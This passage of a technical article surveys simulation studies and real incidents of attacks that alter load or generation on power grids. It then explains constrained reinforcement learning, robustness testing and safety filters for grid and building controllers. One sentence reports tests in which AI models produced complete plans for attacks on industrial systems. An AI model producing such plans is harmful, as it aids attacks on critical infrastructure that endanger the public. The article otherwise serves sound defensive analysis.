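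The outcome therefore depends mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were at the start, as the Polish results also suggest. More lines were carrying a large share of their capacity in the 2008 version than in the 2004 version, which Soltan and colleagues suggest as one reason the 2008 version collapsed. For a grid that operators keep within the N-1 criterion, Huang and colleagues have the stronger case. The 2008 result is better read as a warning about a grid with no margin left. Later research has largely accepted this. Goodridge, Lakshminarayana and Zocca (2023), in *Uncovering Load-Altering Attacks Against N-1 Secure Power Grids*, treat harmful cases as rare events because the criterion makes grids naturally resilient to changes in load.

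The papers also model overloaded lines differently. The 2018 cascade model removed a line as soon as its flow exceeded its rated capacity. A real overloaded line heats up and sags but usually keeps working, and operators may use the extra capacity in an emergency. In the 2019 model, a relay begins to act only when the current exceeds twice the line's limit.

The 2019 model assumes that a line running moderately above its limit never disconnects. This makes the grid look more resilient, because a real line can sag, touch a tree and cause a short circuit. Some lines in the model were also over their limits before the simulated attack began, and the team left them in service, assuming that real relays would not have disconnected them either. The 2019 model may miss some line failures, while the 2018 model probably exaggerates them.

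Load shedding makes the largest difference when demand rises steeply. Huang and colleagues raised demand in the nine-bus test case by 15% and simulated the result in three ways. When they modeled only the flow through the lines, one line overloaded. When they modeled the frequency but not load shedding, all three generators disconnected and the grid blacked out. When they also included load shedding, relays cut off 15% of demand in two steps, the frequency recovered, and every line and generator stayed in service.

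Soltan and colleagues had acknowledged that they did not fully model existing controls such as preventive load shedding, and that their cascades might therefore be a worst case. They also warned that public data may not represent every grid, and that some appliances take several seconds to reach full power, which would make a real rise in demand less abrupt.

### What the second study still found worrying

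Customers can lose power even when the grid avoids a blackout. On the North American grid, shedding 5% of demand disconnects customers using about 4 GW, and the network companies have to coordinate with the grid operator before reconnecting them.

The 30% rise split the grid into regions that behaved as separate islands. After the first round of load shedding, the frequency began to recover in one region, probably because it had more generation, but kept falling in another. Two more rounds stopped the fall, but by then the regions were running at different frequencies. Each island has fewer power stations to rely on if something else fails. The simple formula given earlier for the fall in frequency cannot show such a split because it treats all the rotating machines as one.

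A sudden 30% drop in demand left the grid with too much power, which load shedding cannot fix. The frequency rose until relays disconnected generators providing a quarter of the supply, then settled close to 60 Hz. Much of the disconnected generation was wind power, so the grid lost little inertia. Huang and colleagues suggest deliberately including such generators in the protection against high frequency.

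These results depend on every protection working. Huang and colleagues point out that some past blackouts began when a misconfigured device failed to act, although operators believed they met the N-1 criterion. Their simulations also cover only a short period after the disturbance and spread the extra demand evenly over the grid. In *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, one of whom had worked on the 2019 paper, found that an attacker who knows more about the grid could do more harm than the earlier result suggests.

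The number of devices required is another reason to be cautious about the largest scenarios. If each device is an air conditioner drawing 1 kW, the 1% rise on the North American grid requires about 820,000 of them, the 10% rise more than 8 million and the 30% rise about 24 million. Both papers cite as a precedent Mirai, a network of about 600,000 hijacked devices such as cameras and routers, which use little electricity. An attack on a grid would need powerful appliances, all connected to that grid, and Soltan and colleagues recognize that this requirement is much harder to meet.

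### Britain and the value of batteries

Britain's grid is smaller than the North American one, so the same change in megawatts has a larger effect. Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025), in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, used a model of the British transmission network that NESO had made public, with 36 zones and about 40 GW of demand. They increased demand in repeated simulations until the frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, where load shedding begins.

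Without batteries, a sudden rise of 1,027 MW, or about 2.6% of demand, was enough. With 500 MW of batteries that automatically supply power when the frequency falls, it took 1,541 MW, which is 514 MW more. In the simulations with 400 and 600 MW of batteries, too, each megawatt of batteries allowed the model grid to absorb about one more megawatt of sudden demand.

How the batteries respond also matters. One British service delivers full power when the frequency is 0.2 Hz from normal, and another does so at 0.5 Hz. Both raised the increase in demand needed to trigger load shedding to 1,541 MW. But with the more sensitive service, it took an increase of 1,027 MW to push the model grid's frequency out of its normal range, and the same increase had triggered load shedding without batteries. Maksud and Lakshminarayana also conclude that building short response delays into smart devices would reduce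 the effect of a sudden attack by giving batteries and other reserves time to act.

In this model, without batteries, a 900 MW rise in demand lowered the frequency to about 49.5 Hz, the edge of the legal range, but a rise only 14% larger lowered it to 48.8 Hz, probably because the other reserves had run out. A grid that copes well with one disturbance may therefore be closer to load shedding than its frequency suggests.

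The exact figures are not reliable estimates of Britain's limits today, because NESO based the model on a plan from 2013 and the model uses the same fixed inertia constant for every conventional generator. The case without batteries is a baseline, since batteries are already the main source of fast frequency response in the UK. Maksud and Lakshminarayana hoped that such figures would help the government decide which companies need cybersecurity rules. The UK threshold of 300 MW of controlled load is well below both figures.

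### Flexible demand in Sweden

Myrén and colleagues compared possible attacks with Sweden's forecast flexible capacity. The forecast for 2025 was 1,747 MW, which exceeds the Nordic grid's largest planned single loss of 1,450 MW. They conclude that attacks using flexible devices could disrupt the grid nationally, although an attacker would need to control a substantial share of them.

Their simulation used the 2018 paper's nine-bus test case, scaled to Swedish conditions. To check it, they simulated rises in demand as large as the three Nordic disturbances described earlier. The rise matching the 2,130 MW loss of April 2023 lowered the simulated frequency to 49.17 Hz. The real frequency fell only to 49.3 Hz, partly because it had started slightly high. The model therefore estimates the lowest frequency reasonably well, but its frequency recovers faster than the real grid's, and it contains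 no line limits, protective relays or frequency reserves of its own.

The word "disrupt" needs care here. Across their simulations, Myrén and colleagues found that the lowest frequency fell roughly in a straight line:

lowest frequency = 49.92 − 0.06 · X

where X is the rise in demand as a percentage of Sweden's average generation. The full 1,747 MW is just under 10%, which gives about 49.3 Hz. That is a serious deviation, below the 49.5 Hz mark that the paper uses as a sign of instability, but well above the load-shedding threshold of 48.8 Hz, which the real grid did not reach even after the larger loss of April 2023. For 2025, the evidence supports the possibility of a severe disturbance more than that of a national blackout.

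The forecast for 2030 is more concerning because flexible capacity of 8,000 MW would be more than five times the largest single loss currently planned for. The straight-line formula may not hold for changes this large, because the model doesn't include relays or reserves that can run out, and the British simulation showed that a margin can disappear abruptly.

Myrén and colleagues also simulated a surplus of 1,000 MW, about the capacity expected from Sweden's large batteries in 2025. Without reserves, the frequency rose to 50.4 Hz. When they subtracted the 782 MW that reserves can absorb, the frequency stayed within its normal range. This assumes that the reserves respond instantly, but real reserves take time to respond.

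Batteries are a defense in the British study and part of the threat in the Swedish one. The British result holds only if the batteries follow the grid operator's commands. Zorz (2026), in *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*, claims that compromising 400 grid batteries would instead black out Britain. The benefit of adding batteries therefore depends on how well their operators protect the systems that control them.

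### Solar inverters in Hawaii

Changes in generation can disturb a grid in the same way as changes in demand. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (Raymaker, Asiamah et al., 2026) studied solar inverters on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The researchers counted the inverters that were exposed to the internet and poorly protected, whereas most earlier research assumed some number of compromised devices. The inverters they found had a combined capacity of 41.1 MW. The researchers added these inverters to a synthetic 37-bus model of Oahu's transmission network with a peak demand of 1,100 MW.

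That capacity is less than 4% of peak demand, yet the calculated effects on voltage were large. The acceptable range in the model is 90% to 110% of normal. At 18 of the 37 buses, the worst-case voltage was below 80%, and the lowest was 73%. Voltages that low can damage motors and overheat other equipment. Four buses could slightly exceed the upper limit. Six of the 89 lines could exceed their rated current by up to 12%, close to the level at which operators have to act within minutes. Inverters can have this effect because they influence voltage directly, whereas the demand studies dealt mainly with the balance of power and the flow through lines.

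These figures are upper limits. Raymaker and colleagues assumed full and simultaneous control of every exposed inverter, and calculated the worst result for each bus and line separately, although these results cannot all occur together. The model includes the automatic responses of the island's other generators but calculates only the steady condition that follows. It cannot show which relays would disconnect equipment before the grid reaches that condition, or how many customers would lose power.

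The study also tested compromising smaller shares of the exposed inverter capacity, in steps of 10%. Voltages first fell below the permitted range at 40%, but four lines could already overload at 30%. Protecting most of the exposed inverters would therefore remove the voltage problem in this model, but would not by itself prevent every overload.

### What has happened outside simulation

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by Poland's national incident response team, CERT Polska, describes all the attacks as purely destructive. The wind and solar farms kept generating electricity, but the distribution network operators lost communication with them and could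 no longer control them remotely. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked the destructive program, and customers kept their heating.

Other accounts make the event sound closer to a national blackout. PV Tech's *‘A growing sense of threat’ underpins EU’s cybersecurity act revision* (2026) reports that up to 500,000 people could have lost power, but the Polish investigators' figure of nearly half a million refers to the large plant's heat customers. The article also attributes the attack to a group known as Sandworm, whereas the investigators found a strong overlap with the infrastructure of a different group, known as Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. Raymaker and colleagues cite an estimate that a broader attack than the one that took place could have removed more than a gigawatt of generation.

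CERT Polska found that the attackers had enough access to risk interrupting generation at the farms, but analyses indicated that losing all 30 together would not have affected the stability of the Polish grid at that time. Huang and colleagues found the same kind of margin in simulation, although the Polish attack did not test it.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also hit a smaller heat and power plant serving 50,000 residents. The attack did interrupt production there. A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down, and the plant briefly stopped generating electricity and heat together, but staff responded quickly enough to keep customers' heating on.

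Attacks on the grid's own control systems have caused blackouts. Huang and colleagues recount that about 225,000 customers in Ukraine lost power in December 2015, when attackers disconnected 30 substations for three hours. A second attack a year later cut power to part of Kyiv for more than an hour. In Chile, a 103 MW solar park and its battery went offline on 27 August 2026 after a reported cyberattack and were still unavailable two months later, according to Schock's *Chile* (2026). Schock notes that the cause has not been officially confirmed.

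The Polish, Ukrainian and Chilean events show that attackers are willing to damage energy systems and sometimes succeed, but they affected power stations and network equipment, so they were not load-altering attacks. Attackers have also targeted equipment that consumes electricity. Boero (2026), in *Des pirates pourraient éteindre des milliers de panneaux solaires à distance*, mentions an attack on Danfoss refrigeration equipment and reports a warning from European experts that anyone controlling many solar inverters could destabilize the grid.

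A Danish report described in Evertiq's *Solceller kan bli hackarnas väg in i elnätet* (2026) identifies small private solar systems as especially vulnerable. Each one produces little power, but their control is often concentrated. Uri Sadot, who chairs the digitalization group of the trade association SolarPower Europe, told PV Tech that some inverter suppliers control millions of European systems from a single control center. The large device counts in the earlier studies are therefore less reassuring, because one company's security can matter more than the security of each separate device.

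AI may also lower the skill needed for intrusions. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests by the security company Frenos in which three of ten models produced complete plans for attacks on industrial systems in about 90% of attempts. The tests covered planning, not attacks on working plants.

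## Training controllers under constraints

Besides relying on the grid's spare capacity, developers can train controllers to keep their combined demand within a limit. They usually subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the controllers exceed the limit. As with the comfort range earlier, the controllers can still learn to exceed it when doing so gains more reward than the penalty removes.

### Why a penalty is not a limit

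Suppose a controller can save €50 by running a group of heaters in the cheapest hour, but doing so would overload the local cable by 1 MW. If the penalty is €40 per megawatt of overload, the best-scoring policy overloads the cable. A penalty of €60 per megawatt prevents this, but not on a day when the saving is €70. The smallest penalty that works is called the limit's shadow price, and it changes with the weather, the tariff and the building.

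A penalty weight tuned in one set of scenarios can perform poorly in new buildings. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, compared a firm comfort range with a penalty for leaving it, using a predictive controller for simulated commercial buildings. In the 30 scenarios used for tuning, the best penalty weight scored 0.2% better than the firm range. In 48 new buildings, the same weight scored 3.9% worse than the firm range overall and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. A weight about a third as large scored 7.5% worse than the firm range in the tuning scenarios and 379% worse in the new buildings, because the controller stopped maintaining comfort in almost all of them.

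For some problems, no weight works. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example, which can be read as a control problem. Let x be a setting between 0° and 90°, cos x the running cost and sin x the load on a cable whose limit is 0.5. The best permitted setting is 30°, where the load is exactly 0.5 and the cost is 0.87. With a penalty of weight w, the program instead minimizes

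cos x + w · sin x

For any w below 1, the minimum is at 90°, where the load is twice the limit. For any w above 1, it is at 0°, where the cable carries no load and the cost is highest. At w = 1, the minimum occurs at both angles, so no weight puts it at 30°.

A similar jump occurred in training in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a circle and penalized it for leaving a safe area. The robot accumulated huge penalties when the penalty weight was 1, but never learned to earn any reward when the weight was 5. Penalizing the square of the excess over the safety limit does not solve the problem either. *CSPO* (2026) explains that a smooth penalty of this kind generally matches a true limit only as its weight goes to infinity, and that large weights make training noisy and policies too cautious.

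Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties hide decisions to relax limits. Raising a cable's limit from 20 to 22 MW is a visible change that somebody has to justify, but lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect and look like routine tuning.

Penalties are appropriate when the designer is willing to trade one thing for another. An occupant might accept a slightly cool room for a lower bill, but a cable's capacity does not change with the price of electricity. When Chen and colleagues rescored their results giving comfort very little weight, the penalized controller did up to 28% better than the one with a firm range.

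### Putting the limit into the problem

Reinforcement learning usually treats control as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c at each step and a budget d for the total. The task is to find the policy π that solves

maximize J_R(π) = E[r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …]

subject to J_C(π) = E[c₁ + γ·c₂ + γ²·c₃ + …] ≤ d

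where E is the average over all the ways a run might turn out. The cost could be the number of megawatts by which the load exceeds the cable's capacity. A system with several limits has a separate cost and budget for each. Because d is in the same units as the cost, anyone can compare a finished policy with it.

The budget limits only the average cost. If 99 of 100 runs have no cost and one has a cost of 1,000, the average is 10, and the policy meets a budget of 10. The discount factor γ also gives later costs less weight. With γ = 0.99, an overload 300 steps ahead counts about 5% as much as an immediate one.

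### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to solve this problem keeps a penalty but adjusts its weight during training. The weight is called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a learned price of violation. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its reward and its cost J_C.
2. Change the policy slightly to increase J_R − λ·J_C.
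3. Replace λ with λ + α·(J_C − d), or with zero if the result is negative.

The number α sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. Suppose the budget is 20, α is 0.1 and λ starts at zero. If the policy's cost is 26, λ rises to 0.6, and the next policy update puts more weight on reducing the cost. If the cost later falls to 18, below the budget, λ drops by 0.2. Training settles when the cost matches the budget, or when λ reaches zero because the policy stays within the budget without a penalty.

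*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) shows this sequence in a simulated plant. Early in training, the policy followed the demand for power closely but broke the temperature limits. As the multipliers grew, it stayed within the limits and followed demand where it could. This policy broke the limits less than policies trained with fixed weights.

Achiam and colleagues point out that the method's policy should satisfy the limit once training converges, but that earlier policies may violate it. This matters little in a simulator, but it rules out training without separate safeguards in an occupied building or a working plant.

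Convergence is also hard. The multiplier adds up past errors, so it is still low when violations begin and still high after they stop. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) found in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the resulting swings cause violations during training. They reduced the swings by making the multiplier also respond to the current error and its rate of change, as many industrial controllers do.

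### Constrained policy optimization

Constrained policy optimization, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, aims to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. At each update, it considers only policies that are similar to the current one and have an estimated cost within the limit, then selects the one with the highest estimated reward. It recalculates the multiplier from scratch each time, so the multiplier does not lag behind the policy.

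Small updates make the estimates more reliable, and the team proved how wrong they can be:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here δ limits how far the policy can move in one update, and ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. Unlike the Lagrangian method, this method gives a bound that holds after every update, but the bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the last term is about 140. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so every policy satisfies the bound.

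The working algorithm estimates costs from a limited number of runs and solves a simplified version of the exact problem, so it sometimes produces a policy that breaks the limit. It then makes an update solely to reduce the cost. Achiam and colleagues created a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the policy's cost. In their tests on simulated robots, the method kept the cost close to the limit through most of training, while a Lagrangian version often overshot or overcorrected.

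Both methods produce a fixed policy, which no multiplier corrects after training. Any guarantee covers the policy's average cost under training conditions. When Chen and colleagues trained a Lagrangian controller for longer, its comfort violations kept falling in the training scenarios but rose again in held-out test scenarios.

### One limit for many buildings

A limit on a shared cable raises a further question, which is how much of the capacity each building may use. Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, let buildings settle this by agreeing on a common multiplier. The combined average use of N buildings has to stay below a threshold C. For a given λ, the problem splits into a separate task for each building:

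maximize (own reward) − λ · (own average use)

λ is, in effect, an extra charge on grid electricity. If all the buildings face the same charge, those that can easily reduce their use will reduce it more, and no central program has to plan each building's use.

The team trained each policy in advance on a wide range of values of the multiplier λ, which the policy takes as an input, so it can respond as λ changes during operation. At every step, a building raises its copy of λ if it used more than an equal share, C/N, and lowers it if it used less. It then moves its copy toward the average of its neighbors' copies. This averaging largely cancels the differences between heavy and light users, so the shared value of λ follows the buildings' total use.

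The demand-response experiment simulated seven buildings with solar panels and batteries, two of which needed twice as much electricity as the others. The buildings' controllers had to minimize energy costs while keeping average grid use below 27% of peak demand. They could postpone demand but had to meet it eventually. Over 3,000 time steps, the buildings used an average of 44.89 kWh per step, against a limit of 47.14 kWh, and stayed within the limit in all ten runs. Their costs were 0.086% higher than under a central coordinator with constant access to total grid use.

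When the buildings did not exchange multipliers, they also stayed below the threshold, but only by postponing demand indefinitely. The two large buildings could not meet their needs with an equal share, and their multipliers rose to the maximum of 15. Fixed multipliers did little better. Of the 414 combinations the team tried, only seven met the limit without letting postponed demand grow. With a threshold of 20% of peak demand, even the buildings that exchanged multipliers could not meet their needs.

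The method also ran with 1,000 buildings, far more than most constrained methods can handle, because it makes strong assumptions. Each building acts only on its own state and multiplier, its actions do not affect conditions in other buildings, and total use is the sum of the buildings' individual use. Summing is a reasonable approximation for the load on a cable. The second assumption fails if the price responds to demand, as in the market loop described earlier, or if one building's load lowers its neighbor's voltage. The proof covers only the shared multiplier, not the additional one that makes each building meet its own demand.

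### Why an average does not limit a peak

The buildings' limit applies to their long-run average, which says little about the worst moment. Suppose a network that can carry 20 MW has a load of 10 MW for nine steps and 110 MW for one. The average is

(9 × 10 + 110) / 10 = 20 MW

so the load meets an average limit of 20 MW exactly, although its peak is five and a half times what the network can carry. The average is misleading even for slow heating of the cable, because heat grows with the square of the current. At a constant voltage, this load produces 3.25 times as much heat as a steady 20 MW.

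Amaya-Corredor and colleagues say that average limits suit problems where brief spikes are acceptable. An energy budget may be one, but a protective relay responds to the current at each moment. Their method could also cause the synchronization described earlier, because all buildings of the same type run the same policy and receive almost the same multiplier. They did not report peaks in their experiment, so their results do not show whether this happened.

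Stricter limits treat the same ten steps differently.

| Form of limit | What has to stay within 20 MW | Result for the ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The mean of all steps | 20 MW, passes |
| Probability | At least 90% of the steps | 90%, passes |
| Worst tail | The mean of the highest 10% of steps | 110 MW, fails |
| Every step | Each step separately | 110 MW, fails |

A limit on the probability of overload restricts how often overloads happen but not how large they are. Even if hourly values had to stay within bounds 99% of the time, about 88 hours of overload a year would be allowed. A limit on the average of the worst outcomes takes size into account, but individual steps can still exceed it. Only a limit on every step matches how a relay works.

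In theory, a constrained Markov decision process can express a limit on every step. For example, requiring the total excess load to be zero forbids any overload, because excess load is never negative. But as violations become rare, the policy has fewer examples to learn from, as Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) note in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. They also distinguish being safe now from being able to stay safe. A car that hasn't hit anything may still be going too fast to stop in time.

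### What stricter limits cost

Stricter limits make controllers harder to train. Setting a separate limit for every state requires a multiplier for each one, which usually means training a second neural network to supply the multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that such a network worsens the swings between violation and excessive caution, and calls stable training an open challenge. It proposes an additional penalty that reacts immediately to violations.

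Another approach gives the policy a running total of the cost, so that it can act more cautiously as the total nears the limit. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a version that subtracts the whole accumulated cost from the reward when the total passes the limit. The reward then drops abruptly, which makes it difficult to estimate.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on performance by training a building controller in three ways. The first used a fixed penalty, the second used a Lagrangian multiplier, and the third used a safety filter that replaced each proposed action with the nearest one that a model predicted would keep the room comfortable. The table gives the total loss per step (lower is better) from discomfort, energy cost and emissions, in thousandths, with the part due to discomfort in brackets.

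| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Corrected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

Correcting the actions kept discomfort very low from the start. By the end of training, however, the total loss was twice that of the Lagrangian controller, entirely because of energy and emissions. With the fixed penalty, the controller never learned to stay within the comfort range, even though the penalty's weight was about four times the estimated shadow price. Chen and colleagues suspect that a single reward shared by all the rooms made it hard to learn which room had caused a violation.

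These results do not show how much strict limits reduce performance in general. The longer training used only two runs per method, and the team could not explain why the corrected controller got worse. Their predictive controller performed almost as well with a firm comfort range as with the best penalty. Hao and colleagues also report a small loss of performance in simulated emergency braking of a single car, a much simpler task than coordinating a district. Their method, which estimates the risk of future violations, stayed within the limits from every starting state they tested and came within 1.05% of the optimum on average.

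The number of controllers is a further obstacle. In the comparison by Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, methods that aim to keep every step within a limit and account for how controllers affect one another had handled at most 20 controllers. The heating network in the earlier example serves 10,000 homes.

### How often current algorithms break their limits

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight constrained learning algorithms on industrial planning problems. Its main comparison has eight cases, including scheduling five power stations over a day, running batteries on a small grid, maintaining compressors and blending chemicals. An algorithm met the requirement if its average violation cost was at most 25, so it could pass with some violations.

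The algorithms met this requirement in 22 of the 64 combinations of algorithm and case. The most successful, a Lagrangian method that also limits the size of each update, met it in five of the eight cases. Constrained policy optimization met it in four. An algorithm that used the improved multiplier from Stooke and colleagues met it in only one, although it also differed from the more successful algorithms in other ways, such as learning from stored past experience.

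In five problems, at least one algorithm kept constraint violations within the required limit and came within 35% of the best possible reward. No algorithm did both in chemical blending or in two production-scheduling problems. In these problems, a small change in an action can make a whole schedule impossible, for example because a machine is still busy. Ramanujam and colleagues argue that such jumps make the multipliers erratic and training unstable. Some algorithms, including two on the battery problem, also violated constraints by very different amounts in training and in the final tests.

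Seven of the eight cases involve no randomness, and conventional optimization software can solve them exactly while obeying every constraint. The software uses a complete model of each problem, which a learning algorithm lacks. But where engineers have a good model, these results give them little reason to replace optimization with constrained learning.

The building tests by Chen and colleagues support the same conclusion. On a competition's hidden test buildings, their predictive controller with a firm comfort range had a loss of 0.012, while the learned controllers had losses between 0.035 and 0.059 after 1.2 million training steps. Longer training might narrow the gap.

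### When some controllers are manipulated

All these guarantees describe an average over runs in which every controller follows its trained policy. If someone changes what a few controllers do, the guarantees no longer apply. The other controllers may also respond badly, because they were trained with neighbors that always cooperated. The proof for the shared-multiplier method assumes that every building follows the update rule and passes on its true value.

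An operator who wants a limit to hold anyway has to leave room for the devices that might misbehave. If someone else could take control of 500 of the 10,000 heaters in the earlier example, those 500 might draw 2.5 MW at any moment. However well the other 9,500 were trained, they would have to keep their total draw to 17.5 MW to stay within the network's 20 MW limit.

Aldawsari and Pournaras (2025), in *Optimization under Attack*, note that most methods for coordinating many participants assume cooperation. They used real-world data to simulate more than 28 billion scenarios in which participants, such as households choosing when to use electricity, select plans together, but some put their own interests first. They varied the number of selfish participants, how selfish they were and their position in the network, and traced how coordination at first copes, then becomes inefficient and finally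 fails. Some published defenses work when up to half of the participants are bad, but assume that the bad participants are spread evenly.

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest robustness test of cooperating learned controllers, with 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drone swarms, traffic signals and voltage control based on data from a real grid. The team disturbed the controllers' measurements, actions or environment in 13 ways, ranging from random noise to deliberately harmful changes. Some disturbances affected every controller slightly, while others affected a single controller more strongly.

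Resistance to one kind of disturbance did not carry over to others. Policies that coped with small errors in every controller's actions could fail when a single controller received false measurements. Policies that performed better under normal conditions also tended to perform better under mild disturbances, but this correlation weakened as the disturbances grew. Performance in a test with slight random noise is therefore a poor predictor of performance under deliberate manipulation.

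The controllers' robustness depended heavily on training settings. Giving all controllers the same policy, a common way to save training time, sometimes made them less robust. Li and colleagues chose better settings and raised average performance under disturbance by 34.78% and performance while recovering from one by 60.34%. These figures are average rewards across all four applications, and a high reward does not mean that a voltage or a cable stayed within its limit.

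Developers can also include an adversary in training. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) applies this method to a controller for solar panels, batteries and similar equipment on a local network. When an attacker compromises some of the devices, the learned controller adjusts the others' settings to restore the voltage. Adversarial training prepares the controller for the kinds of attack its developers simulated, but the results of Li and colleagues give little reason to expect the same protection against other kinds.

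## Checking each action before it is carried out

A trained policy can still propose an action that breaks a limit, because training controls only average behavior and covers only the situations in the simulator. A safety filter is a separate program between the policy and the equipment that predicts the result of each proposed action. If the predicted result is within the limits, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise, it corrects the action or replaces it with a fallback, such as leaving the current settings unchanged.

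The check works the same way for any policy, so engineers can retrain the policy without redesigning the filter. But the filter needs some model of the physical system, which Kushwaha and Biron (2026) describe as a key drawback in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*. This model can be simpler than a predictive controller's because it only has to show whether an action would break a limit, not which action is best.

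### Simulating the action first

A shield simulates each proposed action and blocks any that would break a limit. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one on a program that operates a simulated transmission grid. At each step, the program could disconnect one line or do nothing. Disconnecting a line reroutes power, which may relieve an overloaded line. The shield simulated one step ahead and blocked any action that would load a line above 98% of its capacity. If the shield blocked an action, the program did nothing for that step.

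Malik trained the policies on a small grid with 14 buses and ended each run after 200 steps, or earlier if the grid collapsed. Some tests added a line outage, and others ran the policies on a larger grid without retraining them. In the two-level controller in the table, a learned policy chooses a goal for the grid's layout, and a lower layer carries it out.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line load | Vetoes per run |
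|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal | Learned, no shield | 164.3 | 92% | None |
| Small grid, normal | Learned, with shield | 187.6 | 89% | Not reported |
| Small grid, normal | Random choices, with shield | 102.1 | 96% | Not reported |
| Small grid, line outage | Learned, no shield | 50.4 | 121% | None |
| Small grid, line outage | Learned, with shield | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Small grid, line outage | Two-level, with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
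| Large grid | Learned, no shield | 200 | 88% | None |
| Large grid | Shield only | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Two-level, no shield | 200 | 98% | None |
| Large grid | Two-level, with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

After a line outage, the shield made runs with the simpler learned policy last about three times as long, but the average peak load was still 114%, far above the shield's threshold. A veto can stop the program from making things worse, but doing nothing won't relieve a line that is overloaded because another has failed. The same weakness appears with the random choices, which even with a shield kept the grid running for less time than the learned policy did without one.

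The two-level controller survived every outage run and needed almost no vetoes. Malik did not report the same test without the shield, so the result does not show how much the shield contributed. On the large grid, every controller, including the unshielded ones, survived all 200 steps, so that test cannot show whether shielding prevents collapse. The shield did lower the two-level controller's peak load from 98% to 87%.

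A shield that looks one step ahead can also miss an overload that takes several steps to develop, and Malik proposes longer predictions as future work. The shield's predictions were unusually accurate in these tests because it used the simulator's own model of the grid. A shield on a real grid would have to use an approximate model.

### Moving to the nearest allowed action

A veto discards the whole proposal, even if it is only slightly over the limit. A projection instead finds the allowed action closest to the proposed one:

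minimize ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to the limits

where u lists all the settings that the controller can change. Suppose two heating plants share a cable with 10 MW of capacity, and their controllers propose 6 MW and 8 MW. The total is 4 MW too high. The nearest allowed pair is 4 MW and 6 MW, because cutting 2 MW from each plant gives a squared distance of 2² + 2² = 8, while cutting all 4 MW from one plant gives 16.

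"Nearest" refers to the size of the change, not its consequences. The calculation treats a 2 MW cut to a hospital the same as a 2 MW cut to a warehouse unless the designer gives them different weights.

This calculation is easy when the limits are simple sums. Voltages depend on the loads in a more complicated way, and solving the exact equations takes time. Some developers therefore estimate a solution with a neural network, then use a projection layer to move the estimate toward one that satisfies the equations. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a power-grid study in which such a layer left voltage violations of up to 1.04% of the normal voltage. They call this acceptable in operation but not negligible, since the permitted band is only 5% either side of normal.

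The layer cannot guarantee by itself that the limits are met, so the system needs a conventional solver as a fallback. The neural network in that study took less than 0.4 milliseconds and was over 4,000 times faster than conventional solvers, but the system loses this speed advantage whenever it uses the fallback.

Corrections can also keep a policy from learning from its mistakes during training. In another system covered by the review, a lower-level controller adjusted the policy's commands to keep energy storage within its limits. The limits held, but the policy received too little feedback to learn which commands were impossible, so its developers added a penalty to the reward. A training penalty can therefore be combined with a filter that runs during operation. Once the system is running, the number of corrections is also a useful warning sign, and Malik interprets frequent vetoes as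 evidence that a policy fits the limits badly.

### Control barrier functions

A room still within its temperature limit may be warming too fast for the cooling to keep it there. A control barrier function makes the filter intervene earlier by restricting how quickly the system may approach a limit.

The designer chooses a function h that is positive within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. In the discrete-time form used in *Inverse Safety Filtering* (2026), with α for the number that sets the permitted speed of approach, each action has to satisfy

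h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(state)

where α is between 0 and 1. The filter then chooses the action closest to the proposal that meets this condition.

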